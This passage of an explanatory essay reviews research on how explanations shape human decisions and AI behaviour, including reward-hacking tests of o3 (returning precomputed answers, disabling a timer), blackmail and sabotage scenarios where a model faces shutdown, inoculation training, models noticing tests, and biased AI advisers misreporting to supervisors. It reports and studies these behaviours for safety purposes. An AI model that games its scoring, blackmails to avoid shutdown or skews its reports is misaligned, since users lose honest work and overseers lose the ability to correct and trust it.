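These two experiments don't contradict each other, because nobody in the first had both a description and experience. Together they make it hard to predict how long an explanation will influence someone. People may gradually stop heeding a true warning about a rare event as days pass without it happening, yet keep following a false instruction because it changes how they interpret the results.

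Even someone who has accepted an explanation and means to act on it may not do so. The correlation Yang and colleagues found between intention and exercise does not show what effect deliberately changing people's intentions has on their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions and then measured behaviour. Compared with the control groups, intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If the measurements follow bell curves, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but outdid only about 64% of it in behaviour.

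Explanations therefore change what people intend to do more than what they do. The gap is probably smaller for the visitor, who has to turn left or right within seconds and badly wants to get out. It should be larger when people have to repeat a behaviour for months against old habits, as is common when someone explains an objective to a colleague or a pupil.

### Informing and persuading

A change in behaviour also doesn't show that an explanation has informed anyone, because a persuasive speaker can change what a listener does whether or not what he says is true. A listener is informed when she acts differently because she has learned something true that bears on her choice. A speaker can inform and persuade at the same time, as when a charity persuades people with accurate facts.

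Studies of people making decisions with AI advice give reason to doubt that explanations mainly inform. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with an AI system did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Whether the system explained its advice made no detectable difference to performance.

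*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that explanations help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong, rather than having no overall effect because people ignore them. In the experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model added supporting details, people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, so they could notice mistakes when they had something to check.

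Checking advice takes effort, which may explain why people often don't do it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system. How often people accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to understand, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced this over-reliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze.

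Speakers are much more persuasive when they give many reasons quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 text conversations. In one experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

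Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is large for a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, though the money was a bonus people had just received. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another chance to donate and could not detect an effect of either kind of conversation.

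Changes in political attitudes were more lasting, but they also mostly disappeared. Among people who later answered a follow-up survey, the models initially moved agreement with a policy by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months later, 1.9 points remained. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write at human length and speed, it used about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

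Accuracy seems to have mattered little to persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in attitude. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers did not assign people to hear true or false claims, so these are only correlations, but they suggest that listeners rarely told the two apart and that an explanation may leave a listener feeling well informed about something false.

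### A test that separates the two

We can tell whether an explanation informs people or only persuades them by observing what they do when the same speaker is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If it informs them, their behaviour should improve when the explanation is right and stay the same when it is wrong, whereas if it only persuades them, they should follow it in both cases.

Suppose 60 of 100 visitors find the best way out of the building without an announcement. The table shows how many might find it after right and wrong announcements, for each of three ways visitors could react.

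| How visitors react | No announcement | Right announcement | Wrong announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| They follow it without checking | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| They check it first | 60 | 85 | 58 |

An experiment that used only right announcements would favour visitors who follow without checking, because some of those who check will wrongly reject good advice. The value of each reaction depends on how reliable the speaker is. If announcements are right with probability q, the average change in the number who get out the best way is

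q × gain − (1 − q) × harm

For visitors who don't check, the gain is 30 when an announcement is right and the harm is 40 when it is wrong, so they are better off than with no announcement only if q, the share of announcements that are right, is above 57%. For those who check, the gain is 25 and the harm is 2, so q only has to exceed 7%. Following without checking has the higher average when q is above about 88%. It is therefore sensible to trust a very reliable speaker without checking, and checking matters most when nobody knows how reliable the speaker is.

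A "wrong" explanation has to mean one that, if followed, leads the listener to a worse action than they would otherwise have taken. Literal falsehood is a poor test of this, because an overstated warning can still lead everyone to the right action. In the kitchen game, players did better with the incorrect tip that the server should cook once than with no tip, and the correct tip about plating slowed them down.

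The test is fair only if listeners can notice a mistake. The visitor needs the announcement because she can't see whether there is a fire, and if nothing contradicts it, she is right to believe it even when a faulty sensor triggered it. A fair test gives listeners some independent evidence, such as smoke on the stairs or a source they can look up, and varies how hard that evidence is to check. If people follow wrong explanations even when checking is easy, the explanations are persuading them more than informing them.

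Researchers would also need a group that hears only the instruction, "take the west stairs", in both its right and wrong versions. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people were responding to the reasons or just to the recommendation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues made this kind of comparison by showing people the same answers with and without supporting details. The details failed the test because they also made wrong answers more convincing.

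To check for a lasting change in policy, the researchers could let people choose again without a new announcement, once with the fire moved and once a month later. Of the experiments in which machines advised or persuaded people, only Hackenburg and colleagues' included a delay that long, and most of the effect had disappeared by then.

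## Whether explanations change what AI systems do

How long an explanation affects a language model depends on how the model receives it. Suppose a company puts a language model in charge of the alarm in the visitor's building and scores it on how few false alarms it raises. The model could score well by not reporting small fires, so the company wants to explain why the model should report them.

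A company can put the explanation in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This does not change the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to any text, so the explanation has an effect only while it is in the prompt. The company has to supply it again in every new conversation.

The company can also train the model on example answers that report a small fire and give the reasons for reporting it. Training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. The change persists when the prompt contains no explanation, unless further training undoes it.

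A developer can also train the model on documents about the values it should have, such as essays on honest alarms or stories about a conscientious building manager. This training changes the weights too, but the documents convey what a good alarm system is like without demonstrating how to answer anyone. Researchers have usually added such documents before training the model to hold conversations, so the effect has to survive that later training.

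### Telling a model not to cheat

A prompt can fail even when the model understands it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model o3 on programming tasks with automatic scoring (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it. It also disabled a step that the software needed to time the program properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

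METR then took a task on which o3 had cheated in every run and tested four additional instructions in the prompt, with 20 runs for each. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

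An explanation of the objective could add little here, because o3 apparently knew the objective already, like the employee who understood the fire announcement but went back for his laptop. But this was a hard case. Across a broader set of tasks, METR detected cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs. Cheating was far more common on tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring program, perhaps because that made cheating easier and more salient.

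In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the test. In this version, o3 cheated in all ten runs, and telling it explicitly that it had to train a model and couldn't copy the reference one did not help. Adding the sentence "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" reduced cheating to three runs in ten. A difference this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), although a language model judged whether o3 had cheated. o3 seems to have responded to the threat, since the added sentence gives a penalty but no information about what the user wants.

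Other tests have found larger effects. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a 2025 test with four scenarios, found that reward hacking-like behaviour in models from Anthropic and OpenAI depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) put models from several companies in eight situations where they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a sales assistant can't reach its quota without recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong.

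The researchers named the trick available in each situation and told the models not to use it. Cheating fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already seldom cheated. It almost vanished in the sales task but fell much less in the coding tasks. Giving models an honest alternative also helped in some cases. When one task's description was missing and the prompt allowed models to skip it, Grok made up an answer 7% of the time and every other model did so less than 3% of the time.

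Training may explain why the coding tasks were harder to fix. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason, and found that the models cheated between 32% and 170% more often afterwards. The average rise was 301% in coding tasks, which are common in this kind of training, and 43% in the others. A sentence in the prompt probably has least effect where training has rewarded the opposite behaviour. The researchers who wrote the instructions also knew exactly which trick to forbid, which the company with the alarm would not know.

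OpenAI also reported cases in 2026 in which its models acted against instructions or outside the scope it had authorised. These cases show that the problem also occurs outside researchers' tests, but there is no comparison group, so they can't show how often instructions work.

### Learning from comments and from scores

Prompts have more effect when they contain information the model doesn't already have. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that writes such prompts from experience. The program runs a language model on a few tasks and records the steps the model took, its score and any comments from the scorer, such as an error message. A language model then uses this record to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. The program keeps the new prompt if it scores better on the same tasks.

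The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from scores alone. Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is only pass or fail, each attempt yields at most one bit of information, and an attempt with a 5% chance of success yields 0.29 bits on average. A comment that names the document a search should have found can convey much more.

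The table gives the scores of a small model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at each task.

| Task | Untrained | Scores only (GRPO) | Comments and scores (GEPA) | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42 | 43 | 62 | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35 | 39 | 52 | 7,051 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private data | 81 | 87 | 92 | 2,426 |
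| Following precise instructions | 37 | 36 | 39 | 3,593 |
| Mixed mathematics | 49 | 51 | 52 | 1,839 |
| Competition mathematics | 27 | 38 | 32 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45 | 49 | 55 | 3,936 |

The largest gains came on tasks where a few sentences of advice could help. For questions that need several documents, the program's prompt advised searching for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. Competition mathematics may depend more on skill, which written advice may not teach, just as reading the rule for staying upright doesn't teach someone to ride a bicycle. But GRPO led by only about two problems on that test, which has 30.

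GEPA differs from GRPO in two ways, since it learns from comments rather than scores and alters the prompt rather than the weights. MIPROv2, an earlier program, is a closer comparison because it also alters prompts but selects them by score. It averaged 48 across the six tasks.

Part of this difference comes from the search method rather than the comments. Agrawal and colleagues also ran their program with a simpler search that always revised the best prompt so far. The full version also revised prompts that were best at only some problems. On the first four tasks in the table, the simpler version averaged 54.9 and the full one 61.3. MIPROv2 averaged 55.1 on the same tasks, so comments gave no advantage over selecting by score until the researchers combined them with a better search.

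Other models can also use lessons written in words. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Models can also react to words that should make no difference. The researchers had the program search for prompts that would lower performance without changing the task. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The model usually copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

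### Training on reasons as well as actions

Anthropic has compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. Its tests put a model in a fictional situation where an unethical act would serve the model's goal. For example, a model that reads a company's email may learn that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

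In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant had a chance to misbehave but did not. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses after adding an instruction to the prompt. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. They again kept only responses in which the assistant behaved well, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant's actions in these responses were as good as before, but it now tended to discuss its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of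 data doesn't explain the difference.

The reasons appeared in the visible answers because the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking. Such reasons may or may not be the ones that actually determine what a model does.

A much smaller dataset, in which users face the dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked even better. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier accident and suggests ways to speed up approval. Three million tokens of such conversations (a token is a word or part of one) reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as much as 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test did.

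On an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, the model trained on advice also had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of test-like situations.

### How documents change what examples teach

Examples of good behaviour are ambiguous. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents could determine which lesson a model draws from such examples. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different specification of its values. One specification attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie, and similar preferences, to valuing affordable goods. The other attributed the same preferences to an attachment to American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

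The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies given the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these preferences less consistently.

A Bayesian calculation with invented numbers illustrates why documents and examples might work better together. Suppose the documents make it 30% likely that the assistant values affordability, 5% likely that it values American things and 65% likely that it values neither. An assistant with either value would certainly make the cheese choices, and an assistant with neither would make them 10% of the time. After the examples, the probability that it values affordability is

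0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.10) = 72%

Without the documents, the affordability and American explanations might each start at a probability of 5%, and the same examples would raise both to only 26%. This pattern matches what Li and colleagues found, although training a language model is not literally this calculation.

The researchers also tried the method on tests like Anthropic's. They first trained the models on documents, drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, that explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They then trained them on simple conversations. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with step-by-step reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively.

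But with enough conversations of that kind, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without any documents. In that case, the documents mainly reduced the number of training examples needed, by a factor of 10 to 60 depending on the model and the type of conversation.

A further experiment compared explanations with additional rules, using three specifications that shared the same five rules. One contained only these rules, another added many subrules, and the third added explanations of the values behind the rules. The two longer specifications were the same length, and all three produced the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced misbehaviour overall. The table shows how often the models reinterpreted their own rules to justify a harmful act.

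| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Subrules evidently provide part of the benefit, but explanations did more to prevent this kind of self-justification. That matters because written principles leave much room for interpretation.

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. In a model that had otherwise received only general training in conversation, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models recalled the constitution better when trained on the documents than when trained on the same material rewritten as conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values. The researchers suggest this is because models are used to learning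 facts from documents, whereas the conversations could teach them that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

The improvement from documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not conflict with the documents, whereas the alarm model's score would conflict with them.

### Asking for the behaviour one doesn't want

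Words can also limit what a model learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When the researchers put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Putting a sentence about capitals before the same examples instead had the reverse effect.

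They suggest this happens because training changes a model less when the example is less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the sentence and 90% with it. The loss formula used for value profiles gives a loss of about 10 bits without the sentence and 0.15 bits with it, so training has little left to correct when the sentence is in the prompt.

The meaning of the sentence matters. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt of similar form that didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't stop it from spreading. In another test, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

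Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating. They trained a small model entirely on programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of four prompts that asked for such programs, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse. In a separate experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", though few people would notice a difference between the two.

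Kutasov and colleagues report a counterpart to this effect. Training on examples of good behaviour improved the model more when an instruction to stop at nothing came before the examples. The same explanation fits, because the model is less likely to behave well after a request for ruthlessness, so training has more to correct.

But an inoculated model may still have the bad behaviour and show it only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such models did well on standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the inoculation sentence, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning.

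*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a version of inoculation that uses a newly invented word. Sentences that negated the inoculation prompt often still brought out the bad behaviour. Comparing the wording of prompts doesn't fully predict which ones will do this, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the model's internal activity is a better guide. Prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model in a state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

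These models seem to have learned partly what the sentence means and partly to associate similar sentences with certain behaviour. If a company inoculated its alarm model by asking it during training to hide small fires, later writing "never hide small fires" in the prompt might make the model hide more of them.

### What else could explain the improvements

Better behaviour after training on explanations could mean that the model acquired the intended objective. It could also mean that the explanations made the training data more varied, or that the model learned to recognise tests and behave well in them.

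Variety in the training data does help. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to training conversations about harmful requests, the model improved faster on the tests of blackmail and sabotage, even though it never needed the tools. But variety can't explain all of the improvement. When they left out the last step in preparing the advice dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The range of dilemmas was the same, so the difference must have come from the content of the answers.

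That still doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the rewriting could also have improved the advice itself. The earlier comparison, in which misbehaviour fell to 15% or to 3%, has a similar weakness, because the extra instruction may have changed more about the responses than how much they discussed ethics. A stricter control would delete only the reasons from the best answers and train another copy of the model on what remained.

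The cheese experiment controls better for variety in the training data. Both copies trained on the same conversations, and each came to favour the value in its own documents. More varied data could help a model generalise, but it would not explain why one copy preferred cheap things and the other American ones. This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn an objective from an explanation, although the objective was simple and the model small.

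It is harder to rule out that a model recognized the test. Claude Sonnet 4 finished its initial training on text before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so it hadn't read about the test there, but it could still have noticed that a situation seemed staged. This is more of a concern when a model has trained on situations that resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such situations and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test in some cases made it more likely to misbehave.

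The advice dataset is less open to this objection because its conversations look very different from the test. In their own tests, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned being evaluated. They treat this rate as a lower limit on how often models notice, since a model may notice without mentioning it and companies often reveal only summaries of a model's reasoning.

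A model can do well on standard tests and still give misaligned answers elsewhere, even if it doesn't detect that it is being tested. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a fifth of the recipes GPT-4o trained on were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

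A model may also learn an objective as a fact about someone else. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5. But among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they were not merely reciting it.

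Anthropic developed these methods and tested them on its own models, using its own constitution and mostly its own tests. Li and colleagues also worked with Anthropic, but they used models from other companies and released their code, which makes independent checks easier. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. So the company with the alarm would have to change how it scores false alarms as well as explain why small fires matter.

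## Supervising AI systems through explanations

A company that trains its alarm model on reasons still has to find out whether the model understood them. Supervision therefore involves the supervisor explaining what she wants and the system explaining what it is doing or has understood. Either explanation can lose information.

Suppose a café owner has an AI agent place a month's 200 purchasing orders. She tells it to buy the cheapest product that meets her quality standard, but to choose local products when prices are close. By "local" she means grown nearby, but the agent takes it to mean sold by a nearby firm. Both readings lead to the same purchase in 172 orders, but in the other 28, about seven a week, the agent buys something she would not have chosen, such as Spanish tomatoes from a nearby wholesaler.

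Every week the agent reports what it bought and from whom. The owner spots 12 of the 28 mistakes. She thinks they are isolated, so she has the agent replace the products but doesn't explain what she means by "local". She also misreads three entries and sends back products she would have wanted. At the end of the month, 19 purchases are wrong, 16 because the agent misunderstood her and she didn't notice, and three because she misread the report even though the agent had understood her.

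She could have asked the agent at the start to repeat the instruction in its own words. It would have written that it would keep costs down, maintain quality and favour local products when the price difference was small. This paraphrase is correct, but an agent with either reading would have written it, so she couldn't have used it to learn which reading the agent had. She could only have caught a cruder mistake, such as forgetting the quality standard.

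The answer to a question about a case where the readings differ gives her at most one bit. She could ask which tomatoes the agent would buy if a distant wholesaler sold local tomatoes for 3% more than a nearby shop charged for Spanish ones. Even if the agent answers correctly, she learns only that they agree about tomatoes like these, because many different objectives lead to the same choice in any one case.

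### Correcting the reward an agent has inferred

Instead of repeating the instruction, the agent could explain the reward function it has inferred. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, built a method around such explanations. The agent starts with pairs of examples in which someone has ranked one course of behaviour, τ₁, above another, τ₂. It assumes that a reward function R makes this ranking likely if R gives τ₁ more reward:

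P(τ₁ ranked above τ₂ | R) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)))

A larger β means more reliable rankings. The agent uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable reward function, then explains it using test situations taken from the examples. For each situation, it states the reward and how much each feature contributes to it.

A person accepts or rejects each explanation. If she rejects one, the agent shows how another reward function that is still plausible would explain the same situation, and she picks the explanation closer to her own reasoning. The agent then discards every reward function that conflicts with her answers and explains the most probable one left. This repeats until she accepts all the explanations.

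In the paper's main example, a self-driving car learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. No dog ever appears alone, so the car may learn to stop only for a person with a dog, and drive on when a dog is by itself. But when the car explains the reward for meeting a person with a dog, it gives the dog a low weight. The person supervising the car can reject this explanation, even though neither she nor the car has seen a dog alone. The method would help the café owner in the same way. If everything grown nearby had always come from a nearby firm, the agent could not tell from her past orders whether she cared about where things were grown or where the firm was. The agent's explanation would put all the weight on the firm's address, and she could object.

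When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a single complete and correct explanation from the person gives the agent every weight. The agent learns less when the person only chooses between two explanations. If the explanations differ at random, each choice rules out half of the remaining reward functions on average, so seven choices rule out about 99%. Mahmud and colleagues warn that real explanations may not differ at random. In their experiments, reaching the highest accuracy took 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for more complicated rewards.

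The table gives the average reward in five simulated tasks. The third column is for explanations that showed how much each feature mattered and whether it was good or bad. The fourth is for explanations that showed only how much each feature mattered.

| Task | Ranked examples only | With signed weights | With unsigned weights | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
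| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Choosing a road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Signed weights brought four of the five tasks close to the best possible result. With unsigned weights, the car did much worse than with no explanations, because it learned that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them. More ranked examples from the same source did not solve the problem, since accuracy stopped improving after 128 rankings for weighted sums and 1,024 for the more complicated rewards.

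These results come from simulations in which the feedback was always correct. A real supervisor would have to read a list of weights and recognise the wrong ones, and the paper does not test how well people can do that.

### Errors that neither side notices

The loop can correct a wrong weight on any feature that both sides can name. It depends on a shared list of features, and Mahmud and colleagues assume in their analysis that some set of weights on this list expresses what the person wants. In the lava task, the examples contained no lava, but the agent's list of features included it, so feedback could correct the weight on lava. Without lava on the list, the person could have accepted every explanation and still sent the agent into it.

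Suppose the café owner also needs deliveries to avoid the lunchtime rush, but the agent's list contains only price, quality, origin and the firm's address. None of the agent's explanations can then mention delivery times. The owner may pick the best explanation she sees and not think about delivery times until a delivery arrives during the rush.

She and the agent can also agree on a word but mean different things by it. If the list has a single feature called "local", she will approve of its high weight, and the agent will keep buying Spanish tomatoes. The loop also doesn't help if she is wrong about her own objective. She may approve a high weight on local products because she believes she cares about them, then complain about the bills.

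In *REVEALE* (2023), a workshop version of the paper, Mahmud and colleagues suggest that any form of explanation would work if it helps a person interpret the reward function. Words would be easier to read than numbers, but a description such as "price matters a lot and origin matters somewhat" fits many sets of weights. Even careful readers of written principles often disagree about what they imply.

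A language model's verbal explanation also may not give the reasons that determine its choices, because the model writes it as it writes any other text. The agent in the loop cannot misreport what it has learned, because it calculates its explanation directly from the reward function.

### When the agent's aims differ

So far the agent has tried to report accurately. Suppose instead that its developer earns a commission and has trained it to favour larger orders. Only the agent knows how much coffee the café will need next week, and any amount from 0 to 100 kg is equally likely. The owner wants to order that amount, while the agent wants her to order somewhat more. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the actual order and the one it prefers.

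If the supervisor believed exact figures, the agent would overstate them by the extra amount it wants. She would learn to subtract that amount, and the agent would then gain by overstating further. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, an adviser with this kind of bias in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem holds.

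At the boundary between two ranges, the agent must be indifferent between the orders that the two messages would produce. Otherwise it would send the wrong message for amounts near the boundary. Let b be the extra amount it wants, as a share of the whole scale. Indifference then requires each range to be 4b wider than the one below it. With N ranges, these extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, and the lowest range needs some width of its own, so

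2N(N − 1)b < 1

The table applies this to the coffee. The typical error is the square root of the owner's average squared error.

| Extra coffee the agent wants | b | Largest number of messages | Owner's typical error | Error with as many words and shared aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.01 | 7 | 5.7 kg | 4.1 kg |
| 5 kg | 0.05 | 3 | 12.6 kg | 9.6 kg |
| 12 kg | 0.12 | 2 | 18.8 kg | 14.4 kg |
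| 25 kg | 0.25 | 1 | 28.9 kg | 28.9 kg |

An agent that wants 25 kg too much sends the same message for every amount, which conveys nothing. When it wants only 5 kg too much, its three messages mean "under 13 kg", "13 to 47 kg" and "over 47 kg". The highest range is the widest because the agent wants her to believe high figures. More messages would not help, since the agent has no reason to use them accurately.

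A receiver who suspects bias may also doubt an unbiased agent. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is biased. An unbiased sender can convey low values exactly. So if the café owner suspects a commission, she may believe an honest agent when it says she needs little coffee but discount what it says when she needs a lot.

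### What checks and training can change

Crawford and Sobel's limit assumes that messages have no direct effect on payoffs and that the receiver cannot check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An owner who demands sales records along with each estimate is closer to the second case. If she treats a missing record as bad news, the agent gains little by leaving it out. Blume and colleagues describe a model in which lying lowers the sender's payoff, and full revelation is possible there if the quantity in question has no upper limit.

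Several rounds of conversation can convey more than a single round. A small chance that messages get garbled can also let more information through, and Blume and colleagues show that it can benefit both sides at almost every level of bias. In their construction, a garbled message nearly always looks like a low report. The receiver therefore responds to low reports with a somewhat higher action in case they are errors, which gives the sender less reason to exaggerate.

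The limit also assumes an adviser that chooses its messages to get what it wants from a receiver who responds optimally. Trained models may not choose messages this way. The models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues exaggerated by a constant amount, although some could be strategically vague. When told how many ranges the theory predicts, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, while four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

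None of the models used the ranges unprompted. The simulated receiver learned to correct for a constant shift, so using ranges usually lowered a model's payoff. The experiment therefore does not show what models would do if vagueness benefited them.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an adviser that learns what messages to send by trial and error from its own payoff. A biased adviser never settles on a fixed way of reporting. In simulations, it sends the same message for all high values, while its messages reveal low values almost exactly, though it keeps changing how much it inflates them. Both sides still do better than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. But the receiver in this model always knows the adviser's current habits, whereas the café owner would have to keep relearning what "30 kg" means. The adviser is also a very simple learning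 program, so it may be a poor guide to how language models behave.

A biased agent can benefit itself without helping the person it advises at all, even if she knows the rule it uses to make recommendations. Suppose each week's special offer has a 30% chance of being worth taking. If she always declines, she is right 70% of the time. The agent wants her to accept as often as possible, so it recommends every good offer and just enough bad ones that half of its recommendations are right. She then has no reason to ignore its recommendations, so she accepts 60% of offers and is right about half of them. She is also right about the 40% she declines, so overall she is still right 70% of the time.

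*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies this problem for many yes-or-no facts at once. If the facts are independent, reports that are best for the agent give the human no more correct answers than she could have got by guessing without them. If the facts are related, the reports can increase her number of correct answers, but by at most half.

### Whether models' stated reasoning is reliable

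Many language models work through a problem in writing before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. A supervisor may learn more from this text than from a report written for her. A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the reasons that determine the answer, and monitorable if a reader can tell from it when the model misbehaves. It can be monitorable even if it is partly unfaithful. For example, if the purchasing agent writes that the owner never checks invoices, the supervisor learns something important even if the rest of the text is wrong.

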